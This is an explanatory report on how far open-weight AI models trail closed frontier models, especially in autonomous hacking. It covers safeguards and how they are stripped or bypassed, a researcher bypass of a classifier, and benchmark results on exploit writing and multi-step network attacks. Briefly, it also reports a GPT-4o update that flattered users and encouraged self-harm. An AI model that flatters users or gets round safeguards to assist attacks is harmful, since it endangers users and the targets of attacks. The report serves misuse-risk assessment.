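# Open-weight and frontier AI models: how much the gap matters for misuse, and whether prompting narrows it

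## Open-weight models, frontier models and their safeguards

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Finding good values for them makes training expensive. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model without that expense.

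A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. In 2026 the frontier models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (an API). Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can inspect it, block it, or stop serving the customer. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this when someone runs the model on their own machine.

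Someone who wants help breaking into a computer network can try to get it from a stronger, protected model or use a weaker, unprotected one. How much the protections achieve depends on how much weaker the unprotected model is. One common measure of this gap is the lag between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model reaching it. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, but it may differ greatly between kinds of misuse.

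### What publishing the weights allows

Most open-weight releases leave out the training code and data, so they are not open source, though people often call them that. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and to fine-tune it (train it further on new data).

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways open models differ from closed ones. More people can get them, users can customise them more freely, and users can run them locally. The developer cannot take them back and cannot easily monitor what people do with them. These properties also bring benefits, such as letting a hospital keep patient records on its own premises and letting researchers examine internals that an API hides.

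Some use of open-weight models can still be monitored, because many people reach them through hosting companies, which run popular models on their own servers and sell access. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a host knows which model it is serving, so developers and hosts could agree on some monitoring. A misuser who wants privacy can avoid these hosts, but then has to find hardware to run the model.

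### Which protections survive publication

Developers of closed models use several protections together because each one sometimes fails. Refusal training is built into the model's weights, and the rest are deployment safeguards that operate around the hosted model.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It changes the weights, so its effect remains after the developer publishes them, but anyone who holds the weights can remove it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that users have altered specifically to disable safeguards. Each model has to be altered only once, because a skilled team can post an altered copy for ordinary users to download, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) notes. Users of a closed model normally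 can't get such a copy and have to look for a jailbreak, an input meant to make the model answer requests it was trained to refuse.

Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic launched in June 2026, has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on its answers. A flagged request goes to a weaker model instead. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking, and at first even the question "What is protein?" triggered the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The developer of an open-weight model can publish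 a classifier alongside the weights, but users don't have to switch it on. Tse and colleagues still see some use in publishing one, because it prevents accidents and deters unsophisticated users.

Monitoring picks up patterns that no single exchange reveals, such as an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days partly for this reason. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has no traffic to study except what a hosting company agrees to share. Banning accounts also stops working, since a downloaded copy needs no account. The nearest substitute is for a site such as Hugging Face, where developers post open-weight models, to take down harmful altered copies. Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier for casual users, but motivated users can find a copy elsewhere.

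A developer can also restrict its most dangerous model to customers it has vetted. Publishing the weights ends that restriction, but the developer can delay publication to give defenders a head start. The Chinese developer Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, did this with its model GLM-5.3 in 2026. It first had vetted security partners test the model, then opened API access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

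As a last resort, a company can withdraw a model that it hosts. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month and which OpenAI cannot recall. Anthropic made a more drastic withdrawal after the US government, on June 12, 2026, barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. It restored access on July 1, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Such an order would have had little effect on copies of published weights.

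So of these protections, only refusal training still works after a model's weights are published, and only against people who don't try to remove it. A sturdier option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times more effective at preventing later harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology in some studies, but that one attempt on gpt-oss did not work. They reach no conclusion about filtering out hacking knowledge, because attackers and defenders use much the same skills, and a model without them would be less useful to programmers.

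### Large and small open-weight models

Open-weight models vary widely in size. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found in *Beyond the Binary* that among the ten text models downloaded most from Hugging Face in mid-2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Much larger models are usually more capable, and they are also much harder to run. The largest need data-centre hardware, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from tampering with them comes mainly from well-resourced actors, who have the computing power and expertise. Here, a small model is one that runs on a single consumer graphics card or a workstation.

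The largest open-weight models are the most capable ("less than a year behind the frontier") and the smallest are the most convenient ("anyone can run it at home, unobserved"), but many arguments attribute both advantages to a single model. The usual lag figures compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one, so they describe models that few people can run at home. Someone without a data centre can rent a large model from a hosting company, but then the requests go through somebody else's servers. Someone who wants both low cost and privacy is left with a small model, which is further behind the frontier than the headline figure. That wider gap may not matter for every purpose, since writing a scam email presumably requires a less capable model than finding an unknown flaw in an operating system.

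### Marginal risk and uplift

The marginal risk of a model is the risk it adds beyond that from existing models and other tools. Kapoor and colleagues made the concept central to the debate about open models. They reviewed seven kinds of misuse, from disinformation to biological weapons, and found that past studies had mostly not measured marginal risk. For example, a study might show that a model would explain something dangerous without checking whether a web search would give the same explanation.

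How much a model adds to the risk of misuse depends on the baseline. For a new open-weight model, the baseline is the models and tools that people can already use. For a closed frontier model whose safeguards have failed, it includes the best open-weight model. Anthropic used this reasoning in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran the same cases on weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the failure gave an attacker almost nothing new. This is the right comparison to make, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in the finding.

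Bengio and colleagues point out that assessments of marginal risk can miss how small increases add up. Suppose each new release raises some risk by 5% over the one before, and everyone judges 5% acceptable. After ten releases the risk is 63% higher, although nobody decided to accept an increase of that size.

Uplift is a narrower concept, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they have. The direct way to measure it is an uplift trial, in which some participants get the model, others do not, and researchers compare how far each group gets. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists such trials as one of three main methods for evaluating misuse risk, along with automated tests and red-teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous behaviour. Trials measure what people manage to do with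 the model, while the other two methods measure the model itself.

A model can give a great deal of uplift and still add little marginal risk. Novices may do far better with a new model than with a search engine, but if they would have done equally well with a model that has been on Hugging Face for six months, publishing the new one adds little risk.

### Capability, elicitation and compliance

Whether someone succeeds in misusing a model depends on what the model can do, how much of that the user can draw out, and whether the model complies.

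Elicitation is the practice of drawing out a model's best performance. It includes better prompts, further training and building a scaffold (many sources say "harness"), the software around a model that gives it tools, splits work into steps and checks the results. Output constraints, which fix the form of an answer with a template, a schema or a length limit, can also improve or worsen performance. A jailbreak, by contrast, gets a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, but cannot give it an ability it lacks. People tend to confuse elicitation with jailbreaking when they discuss "prompting", so a clever prompt seems to make a weak model dangerous when it has only stopped the model from refusing.

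Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show that a very capable model may still not comply with a request. They are the same underlying model, sold by Anthropic under different names because their safeguards differ. In June 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, while Fable 5's classifiers kept it from making any progress on cybersecurity tasks. For anyone who can find a copy of an open-weight model altered to comply, the remaining limits are how capable the model is and how well they can elicit that capability.

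### An access barrier in practice

An access barrier is the obstacle misusers face when the most capable models are closed and guarded. The clearest example so far is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the reason was that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could write working exploits for many of them with no human steering. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which draws on about fifteen hacking benchmarks, supports the claim of a major advance in exploit development.

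Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model. In June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements first.

At that point Anthropic was relying on restricted access because it had no other safeguard that was strong enough. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated June 2, says that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later Anthropic judged its new classifiers good enough and released Fable 5 to the public. After nine weeks of restricted access, anyone could now use a model of this class, with classifiers determining which requests it would answer. Vetted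 security professionals can still get access with fewer restrictions, and since October Anthropic has sorted them into three tiers.

In the June 2 announcement, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. The early end of that range is December 2026.

### Two questions that evidence could answer

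The gap matters for misuse to the extent that a person would do better on a given task, at a given date, with a frontier model without safeguards than with the best open-weight model they could actually run, without refusals. Testing this fairly requires giving both models the same tools and the same effort. If the difference is small, the access barrier protects very little, but if it is large, the barrier offers some protection until open-weight models catch up.

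To find out whether prompting narrows the gap, researchers need to give the same prompt or scaffold to both the open-weight model and the frontier model and see whether the difference in their scores shrinks. Testing only the open-weight model isn't enough, because the same help may improve the frontier model by as much or more. Two of Anthropic's own tests on computer games suggest that the result is hard to predict. Earlier Claude models struggled at Pokémon FireRed even with scaffolds full of extra tools, while Fable 5 finished it with a minimal one, so the stronger model needed less help. In the card game Slay the Spire, though, giving the models a file for notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as that of the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the gap grew. But if a scaffold makes an open-weight model good enough for a particular attack, the attacker may not care how much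 better the frontier model has become.

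## Measuring how far open-weight models are behind

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag. Suppose an open-weight model scores S on some test and its weights come out on date D. If T is the first date on which a closed model had scored S or more on the same test, then

lag = D − T

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this formula to major releases since May 2024. The scores come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an estimate of general capability across all the tests the company runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337. Its weights came out on November 4, 2026, a lag of 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to reach that score. Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, scored 323 and came out on December 1, 175 days after Claude Fable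 5 reached that level.

For December 3, though, Raschka gives 93 days for Kimi and 177 for Ergo. The models hadn't changed, but he had replaced D with the current date, so the lag now measures how long ago the best closed models reached the level that a downloadable model matches today. That number rises by one every day until someone publishes better weights, so anyone quoting a lag needs to give the date too.

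The formula doesn't use the score of the best closed model on the day. On December 3 that model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi and 45 more than Ergo. If it had scored 500, neither lag would have changed.

Lags also vary a lot between models. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the same formula to a different Artificial Analysis score, the Intelligence Index, and included only the 23 open-weight models that had beaten every earlier open-weight model. Their lags ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3.

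### Epoch AI's averages

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead averages the gap over time using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the index's method, which estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, so that two models can be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmark.

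In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of about three months, or 7 index points, since January 2023. In May 2026 it estimated a lag of four months, or 8 points, for the year so far. The difference may not reflect a trend, because the 90% interval for the earlier estimate ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch changed its procedure between the two estimates.

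Epoch also uses a more lenient rule than the formula above. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the results. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. If Epoch required a strictly higher score, the May figure would rise from four months to six.

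### The CAISI scale

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a scale that works like chess ratings. Its method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability p that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ). Raising θ by a fixed amount therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whether the task is easy or hard. On CAISI's charts, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten, and a 200-point increase multiplies them by √10, or about 3.2.

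Take a task that the weaker model solves half the time. Its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1, so it succeeds 10 times in 11, or about 91% of the time. The same lead looks quite different on other tasks:

| Weaker model solves the task | Model 200 points ahead | Model 400 points ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of the time | 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
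| 90% | 97% | 99% |

A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, but the technology news site The Decoder described it as "a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task". That is nearly right for tasks the weaker model almost never solves, but impossible for any task it solves more than 10% of the time, because the stronger model's probability would have to exceed 100%.

Open-weight models look further behind on this scale than on the Artificial Analysis indexes. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026, while yaroslavvb's figure for the same model is 2.2 months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months compared with yaroslavvb's 3.4.

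### Public and private benchmarks

Part of the disagreement probably comes from which tests people use. In a 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones, whose questions anyone can download, and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose owners keep the questions secret.

The comparison set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, it measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. This gave about 110 measured gaps. The count leaves out thresholds that no open-weight model has reached yet, because those gaps are still growing.

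The most likely reason for the difference is that developers can train for a public test. Published questions may end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. A developer can also keep adjusting a model in whatever way raises its score. Closed developers can do both too, so these practices explain the difference only if open-weight developers use them more, which Epoch AI considers plausible.

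Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, presumes in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to appear close behind the best closed models. But he rejects the idea that this fully explains their success, and calls their models "genuinely strong". He also says that leading American companies pay enormous sums for new simulated tasks to train on, and that developers further back buy the same tasks later at a steep discount. This helps open-weight models keep up in programming. Lambert expects them to struggle more in fields like law, accounting and healthcare, where the data is more private, though he says the evidence there is very limited.

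In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was much further behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on an unpublished benchmark than on a public one. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing bugs in real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The difference remains when the scores are converted to odds, which adjusts for scores being closer together near the top of a test. GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified and about 5 times on PortBench. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

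Private benchmarks may also exaggerate the lag. To keep the questions away from the developer, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may serve slightly faulty versions. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two tests. Some private questions have also reached developers of closed models. OpenAI, for instance, had access to part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. And since testers usually try more closed models than open-weight ones, a closed model is more likely to cross a threshold early by luck. The estimate of 8 to 10 months may therefore be somewhat too high, while the estimate of 4 to 6 months is probably too low.

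### One number for many abilities

CAISI's formula assumes that tasks differ only in difficulty, so a model that is better at one task is better at all of them. In practice, a model can lead on some kinds of task and trail on others. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, Moonshot's July flagship, led a ranking for building web pages and nearly tied with the best closed model on work in a computer terminal. On professional knowledge work, it was 92 rating points behind Fable 5. If those points work like chess ratings, graders would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63% of the time.

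The lag varies in the same way. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate of about seven months for reasoning about photos of half-built furniture. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, gives figures of four to seven months for hacking.

The measured lag of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, varies unusually widely between benchmarks. The model was level with the best closed model of the day on Epoch's index, but 71 days behind on the Progress Index. On WeirdML, a private test built from unusual machine-learning problems, it only caught up with GPT-4, which was more than a year old. In 2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported that open-weight models had still not matched OpenAI's o1 on WeirdML after 11 months.

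### Jumps and unreleased models

Open-weight and frontier developers both release models in bursts. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) notes that all three leading open-weight models of late April had come out in a single week. The lag grows between bursts of open-weight releases and drops suddenly when new models come out, so measuring it on release day gives its lowest value. Epoch avoids this problem by averaging the lag day by day.

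Jumps also make the trend depend on the starting date. The 17-benchmark comparison found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. On yaroslavvb's chart, the gap peaked less than a month earlier, with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and has narrowed since.

Raschka may also understate the gap because he counts from the first publicly available model, and he notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, nine weeks before it released Fable 5. If Mythos Preview would also have scored at least 323 on the Progress Index, then Amazon Ergo was 238 days behind the first closed model at its level, instead of 175.

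### Why a short lag can hide a large difference

The gap in ability that a given lag represents depends on how fast closed models are improving. Mozilla calculated this gap using the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If the time horizon of closed models doubles every d months, a lag of L months means that they can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as open-weight models can. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, which gives a factor of 1.74. With a doubling time of 2.2 months, the same lag would give a factor of four.

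When progress speeds up, open-weight models can stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in what they can do. Mozilla's own fit suggests the opposite trend, with the time horizon of open-weight models doubling faster, every 3.9 months. But Mozilla calls the calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's.

For example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level. By then Fable 5 had been out for a week and scored 60, a nine-point gap that the lag doesn't measure.

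Epoch's average has the same feature. The lag is only four months, but the 8-point gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Index points have no meaning on their own, but Epoch AI noted when it launched the index that 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, a model 8 points ahead could complete tasks about three times as long.

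### Small models

The figures above are for the largest open-weight models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in real use might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. Much better small models have come out since then.

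In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* reported that Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39 on the Intelligence Index and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42. The numbers in the names are billions of parameters. Both models can run on a MacBook after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Gemma's score equalled that of GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting. GPT-5 had come out almost eight months earlier, so Gemma was at least that far behind closed models, and further if an earlier closed model had already scored 39.

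Four months later a newer Alibaba model of the same size, Qwen 3.8 27B, scored 52. That was one point below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). In April the best small model had been nine points below the best large open-weight model. GPT-5.4 had reached GLM-5.2's level in March, which suggests that Qwen 3.8 27B lags it by roughly five months or more.

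Small models do worse in Mozilla's September report, where the best model that fits on one graphics processor is 23 points below the top of the index and the best that fits on one server is 10 points below. Mozilla probably hadn't counted the new Qwen model, because a model with 52 points would be 23 below the top only if the leader scored 75, and Fable 5 had scored 60 in June.

Qwen 3.8 27B may not really be that close to models almost thirty times its size. Artificial Analysis has since moved to a harder version of the index, with more long tasks such as office work and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, the model scores 20 on this version. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, so the drop from 52 doesn't mean the lag has grown. To find the lag on the new version, one would have to look up when a closed model first scored 20 on it.

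Small models are also especially weak on factual knowledge. On a test of both knowledge and avoiding made-up answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B −45, against −10 for GPT-5. A 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored −30. Artificial Analysis concludes that small models can't make up for this by reasoning longer. Yet Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 by 55 to 46 on tasks where a model uses tools over many steps. A small model may therefore be much further behind on a task that depends on remembering specialised facts than on one where it can try something and check the result.

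## The gap in hacking ability

Government testers in Britain and the United States have run open-weight and closed models through the same hacking exercises, so they can estimate the lag in hacking ability directly instead of inferring it from general benchmarks. In a detailed comparison published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, and estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI had earlier estimated 6 to 10 months from internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

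### Single tasks

AISI's 70 "narrow" tasks each require a particular skill, such as attacking a website, working out what a program does without its source code, or breaking weak encryption. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need. A technical person who knows little about security could do 18 of them, while 25 need roughly one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model got five attempts at every task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

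GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. This was true at all four levels of difficulty, although the expert level had only eight tasks, too few to reveal a modest difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Token limits could distort this kind of comparison, because AISI has found that raising them changes how capable models appear. AISI also tested the models on a larger set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

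CAISI, using different tests, also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. It had put the model six months behind the frontier in general ability, so by CAISI's measure GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

Open-weight models had been much weaker not long before. On CVE-Bench, which uses publicly catalogued software flaws, CAISI measured DeepSeek R1 at 26.7% and the later Kimi K2 Thinking at 50.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 each scored about 66%. The gap already depended on the test. On another benchmark, Cybench, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5%, slightly above Opus 4 at 46.9% but far below GPT-5 at 73.5%.

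### Long attacks

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network, with about 20 machines on four connected subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

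No model had completed the whole attack before April 2026. Then Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking even when it was new. Both open-weight models were therefore further behind on the long attack than on the single tasks. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks, but says its other ranges gave broadly similar results.

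This is probably partly because the steps come in a fixed order. A model that lacks one skill might fail one or two of the 70 separate tasks and still pass the rest. If it needs that skill at step 12 of an attack, it can't reach the 20 steps after that. GLM-5.2's runs roughly fit this pattern. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled.

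Small differences in reliability also compound over a long attack. Suppose one model completes each step 98% of the time and another 95% of the time. If a failed step ends the run, the first model finishes a 32-step attack in 0.98^32, or 52%, of its runs, and the second in 0.95^32, or 19%. Real models can retry failed steps, so this exaggerates the effect.

A model might also stall for lack of persistence. In a long attack, it has to remember what it has found, revise its plan and keep going through millions of tokens, and it could lose track even if it is good at every individual step. AISI says it can't distinguish this from a lack of hacking skill using its records of how far each model got, since a run that ends at step 11 looks the same either way. Giving the model the next step as a separate task would help to distinguish the two. This matters for whether prompting narrows the gap,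 because a scaffold that keeps notes could plausibly help a model that loses track, but it's less clear whether it would help one that lacks the skill.

### How much better the best closed models were

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task closed models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, if open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the trend predicted, so the factor was probably higher by the summer.

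CAISI's test scores show the difference. One test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the vulnerability, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns up to 16 "flags" per vulnerability as the exploit progresses from triggering a crash to taking control, and its score is the share of flags it captures. Another test, CTF-Archive, consists of difficult "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a definite solution.

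| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2, despite being two months older. Opus 4.8 was only nine points ahead of GLM-5.2 on the puzzles, so the gap depends a good deal on which leading closed model is compared.

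Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 but significantly below the best closed models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points between reports mean little.

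These averages also hide the result that would matter most to an attacker. The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. Kimi K3's score was over 40% of theirs, but it never achieved arbitrary code execution, so on this test it would not have given an attacker an exploit that takes over a browser.

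The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this weakness may come from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so anyone collecting Claude's answers would get few examples of exploit writing. If that's right, deployment safeguards on closed models also slow down the open-weight models that learn from them. But this would not have held Moonshot back for long. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the October successor as built on the same base with substantially more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). By then, Moonshot was concerned enough about the model's ability to write exploits that it reduced this ability before publishing the weights.

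On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had also completed it, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. With so few runs, luck could easily explain the difference between Kimi K3's one success and the three that Mythos Preview had in April. Luck is a poor explanation for the difference between one success and seven, because a split that uneven would occur only about once in 50 such comparisons if the two models were equally good.

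Less than four months after a closed model first completed this attack, an open-weight developer had a model that could do it too. But by then the best closed models had gone from succeeding occasionally to succeeding most of the time.

### Whether the lag has held

In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), which uses a version of its index that covers only hacking. It found that the best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had estimated the general lag at four months, so its figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than overall. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2.

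The two results may not conflict, because they concern different models and measure the lag from different dates. AISI measured back from the day an open-weight model came out, whereas Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, compare "today's best open-weight model" with closed models from 6 to 7 months ago. Counting to the present gives a longer lag, as it did in Raschka's figures. A separate study of task lengths, summarised in 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, found a lag of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5.

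GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits despite being half a year behind frontier models. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, so anyone who reads the code can learn about the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attack would have required only one click from the user.

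AISI tested the question again in December. Its new post, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), covers three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model that AISI has found to perform at this level. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results for each range:

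- "Doing Life" is a small company network that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine. Starting from inside, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and reached step 20 on average. Mythos 5 completed it in two and reached step 19.
- "Doing Life Advanced" makes the model start from outside, with no passwords and only one vulnerable website to attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never did, though it got as far as step 21 and its average was similar.
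- "Zero Energy" is the hardest range. AISI did not plant any route into it, and a security review found none. Both models failed all 12 attempts.

The two models look equal in these results, but Faisal notes AISI's warning that 10 to 12 attempts are too few to rule out a modest difference. AISI also did not test exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been weakest.

AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held". Faisal counts about four and a half months between Mythos 5 in June and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The lag is almost five months if measured to the publication of the weights in November. If Mythos Preview would already have done as well on these ranges in April, the lag is almost seven months.

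| Tests | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, single tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, single tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
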